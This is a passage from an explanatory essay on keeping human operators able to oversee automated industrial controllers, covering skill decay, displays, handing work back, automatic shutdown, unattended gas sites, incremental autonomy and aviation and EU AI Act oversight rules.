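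In the third study, average output fell from 490 litres to 44 without a refresher, and from 435 to 294 with practice. These figures overstate the decline, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts after training with the first attempt in the final test. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem. However, the practice group ran the plant four times and the test group only once, so the practice group's advantage may come from the amount of practice rather than the kind.

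These were students with two hours' training and a gap of two weeks. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies and similarly concluded that any refresher is better than none but that skills still decline somewhat. It also found that a simulator's physical realism matters less for retaining complex skills than whether trainees have to think as they would on the job, which helps companies that can't afford a replica control room. But the review found no study of refreshers for whole teams, although a crew usually handles an upset together.

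The main expense is people's time. Operators on a course aren't on shift, and someone has to update the simulator whenever the plant changes.

The gap between simulator and plant limits the training of operators as well as learned controllers. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and software that can't reproduce a pump sucking in gas can't train a person or a controller to handle one. Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. Klostermann and colleagues report that people who had learned how the parts of a system interact could also cope better with new situations.

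Hollnagel and Dekker are more sceptical of training, because companies often use it to make people behave as designers imagined they would. But in unusual situations, departing from the procedure can be safer than following it. Their objection applies more to drills with one correct answer than to exercises that require operators to work out an unfamiliar problem.

### Displays that show the automation's limits

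A display can show the controller's target, its next action and how much further it can adjust. For example, a plot of the steam valve's remaining travel would have revealed the fouled heat exchanger in the first week. Bainbridge thinks the automation should also monitor for such unusual movements, and that its own failures should be obvious.

Tove Helldin and colleagues tested such a display in 2013 with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and half the drivers could see a continuous indication of how well the car could cope. On average, these drivers took control faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less, which was appropriate in the conditions.

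A driver in a snowstorm has reason to look at the display, but Bainbridge doubts that operators will watch one if the controller hardly ever fails. If a computer can calculate what the readings should be, it can also compare them with the actual readings and sound an alarm. She also suggests that people may learn less about a process from a display so clear that they don't have to think. Klostermann and colleagues describe software that directs operators' eyes to the relevant part of the screen. It increased production and reduced errors, but it didn't stop skills from fading.

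This kind of display can show only the limits that the system detects. In the cooling trials, an operator could easily have watched how far the controller's ten networks disagreed. But a level sensor frozen at an ordinary value might lead all ten networks to make the same mistake. They would then agree, and the display would show high confidence.

### Automation that hands work back

Adaptive automation changes the division of work while the system is running. It can take over tasks when operators are overloaded and return them when they have little to do. In a 1979 experiment that Bainbridge describes, a computer began making decisions when one other task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, but only when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control.

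The most relevant test of handing work back to people is a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. It used a flight-simulation task like the one in Parasuraman's 1993 study, in which automation monitored the engines. All participants were poor at noticing faults the automation missed. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had not been given the task back.

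The remedy takes only ten minutes of work, but the whole experiment lasted just an hour and a half, so it can't show how often a plant would have to repeat the exercise over a year. The handover also has risks. Bainbridge notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and that they must always know which tasks the computer is doing. If a controller returned a valve to the operator during an alarm flood, the handover could cause the problem it was meant to prevent.

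People don't always use a computer's help as designers expect. Bainbridge cites a study in which people left most of the work to the computer when they had little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. Companies also can't keep operators alert by making the automation fail on purpose, because the operators would stop trusting it.

### Stopping instead of handing over

If a plant stops itself whenever its controller meets a situation it can't handle, nobody has to take over within minutes. The price is

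yearly cost = stops per year × cost per stop

Suppose each stop costs €100,000 in lost product and restart work. Keeping one operator in the control room around the clock takes about five people and costs €400,000 a year. If the controller needs intervention ten times a year, stopping automatically each time costs €1 million, so operators are cheaper as long as they can prevent most of the stops. If it needs intervention only twice a year, automatic stops cost €200,000, and the company is better off letting the plant stop.

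Better automation makes automatic shutdown more affordable and gives operators less practice. If a plant can stop safely, relying on operators to take over quickly therefore becomes harder to justify as the controller improves.

Some plants remain dangerous after production stops. When Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical factory in Texas in 2017, its operators could no longer keep a stored material cold. It decomposed and caught fire, endangering people up to 1.5 miles (2.4 km) away. Stopping production could not remove this hazard, because the stored material still needed cooling. Klostermann and colleagues add that the site had flooded before, but none of its experienced operators could remember a flood that severe.

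### Buying time with a bigger tank

Where a plant can't stop, its owner can give people longer to respond. For a tank,

time to overflow = free volume ÷ (inflow − outflow)

At 15 minutes per tank, the operator in the earlier example would take 135 minutes to reach the tenth tank, which would have overflowed long before. Each tank fills at 30 m³ per hour, so it would need 67.5 m³ of free space to last that long, about three times the 22 m³ it has.

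Extra buffers also simplify a plant, as Borghesan and colleagues point out, but bigger tanks cost money and take up land. If the tanks hold something flammable or toxic, they can make a leak worse, unless operators keep the extra space empty. A spare pump that starts automatically would avoid this, though it wouldn't help if the power failure stopped both pumps.

### Sites that already run unattended

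The best-known example is the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Chemical Processing's *Shell Showcases Success With Autonomous Plant* (2020) reports a talk about it by Shell engineer Peter Kwaspen. Two operators remotely supervised the field's 29 production clusters, which were spread over more than 900 km². They set a production target and otherwise left the installation alone. Robots made routine inspections, and crews overhauled each cluster every couple of years.

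This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures for failures or stops. The Dutch government ended regular production at Groningen in October 2023 because gas extraction was causing earthquakes, not because of the automation. The field is also weak evidence about learned controllers, because its automation dates back to a 1990s redesign and gas wells are much simpler than a refinery. When a cluster stops, its gas stays safely in the ground, so two people could probably look after 29 clusters without having to rush.

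Borghesan and colleagues write that several subsea processing plants in the North Sea run in much the same way. Equinor's Åsgard station, about 300 m down in the Norwegian Sea, has compressed gas on the seabed since 2015. Field operators can't walk over to a subsea valve to check it, so designers had to manage without them from the beginning. According to Isaksson and Gamer, Equinor had also announced plans by 2020 for an unmanned platform in the Krafla field.

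People still choose the production target and do the maintenance at these unattended sites. Remote supervision also adds a risk, because a broken communications link leaves nobody in charge of the plant. Borghesan and colleagues point out that the automation then has to take over from the human, the reverse of the usual arrangement in a car. They suggest equipment on site that can pause the plant or shut it down safely.

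### Step by step, or all at once?

Borghesan and colleagues suspect that operators' disengagement could limit how far autonomy can be added in small steps, but they give the idea only one sentence. Adding a third stage to the earlier invented figures for botched takeovers shows how this might happen.

| Stage | Failures per 10,000 hours | Takeovers botched | Accidents per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
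| Today | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Intermediate | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Advanced | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The advanced stage is the safest, but a company that moves one stage at a time must first accept more accidents than it has today, so a cautious company would stop at the first stage. This obstacle disappears if operators keep enough skill to botch less than 20% of takeovers at the intermediate stage. It also disappears if the plant can shut itself down, because a botched takeover then leads to lost production instead of an accident. The obstacle is therefore most likely to exist where stopping is dangerous and operators get little practice.

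The strongest argument for small steps is that engineers learn from each one. Advice-only operation reveals constraints that nobody had written down, and the old controls are still there if the new ones fail. Existing plants often have no alternative to small steps, and Kwaspen said that full autonomy would be extremely difficult in plants built for human operation. One successful small step, the one-button start-up at Aasta Hansteen, automated a single laborious task and left the rest of the platform's operation unchanged.

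Those who prefer to jump straight to full autonomy argue that partial automation is the dangerous stage. Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, came to this view after filming employees testing a system for motorways. In 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, said that some had napped or put on make-up at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). The company gave up on cars that hand control back to their drivers. Groningen also jumped to autonomy, through a complete redesign.

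A jump has to work without the evidence that small steps would have provided. No single plant can quickly collect the operating hours needed to prove a controller safe, and a company that dismisses its operators can't easily get their knowledge back. Waymo's jump was less abrupt than it sounds, because trained people sat behind the wheel during years of testing and the company expanded one area at a time.

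Plants can do something similar by automating one unit completely before they start on the next. Borghesan and colleagues sketch a plant in which one unit needs no supervision while people still run or supervise its neighbours. Operators keep practising on the neighbouring units, and nobody has to take over the autonomous unit at short notice. This works best if a buffer separates the units, because in a tightly coupled plant an upset in the autonomous unit would quickly spread to the others.

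### What the rules require

Klostermann and colleagues report that refresher training is mandatory in some high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear power and shipping, but not in others. Even in aviation, the advice to fly by hand on ordinary flights isn't binding.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends practices for manual flying, managing automation and monitoring. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the agency was preparing the circular because crews had persistent difficulty managing automation. In *AC 120-123*, a post on a pilots' forum, bLizZuE quotes a passage that encourages pilots to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals at least periodically.

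The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives similar advice. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) stressed manual flying in regular simulator training and, when appropriate, on actual flights. The revised bulletin, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), says its recommendations are not mandatory.

Practising hand-flying alone would leave an important gap, because pilots would not practise tracking the route while the computer did it for them. Hand-flying was the skill that had lasted better among the Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator study.

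Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

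These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI built into regulated products other than machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. A learned controller that only saves fuel, while separate equipment handles safety, may not count as high-risk.

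Making someone responsible for overseeing a system doesn't make them able to do it. The operator in the Uber test car had the duty and authority to intervene, and a brake pedal to do it with, but she was watching television. Besides assigning responsibility, Article 14 requires designers to provide the means of oversight and identifies over-reliance as a problem. But it sets no requirements for how often operators practise, how quickly they respond, or what share of takeovers they get right. Its requirement for a safe halt may prove the most useful part in industry, because designers must find a safe state for the plant. Some processes, such as the refrigerated store in Texas, may not have a safe state that is easy to reach.

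A company can measure its operators' ability directly. If its crews handle about 30 simulated upsets without botching one, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they botch fewer than 10% of such takeovers. Five crews that each drill once a month would finish in six months, whereas proving a controller reliable can take decades. The drills should be unannounced and come before any refresher course, because a crew that practised yesterday will do better than the crew that happens to be on shift when a sensor freezes.
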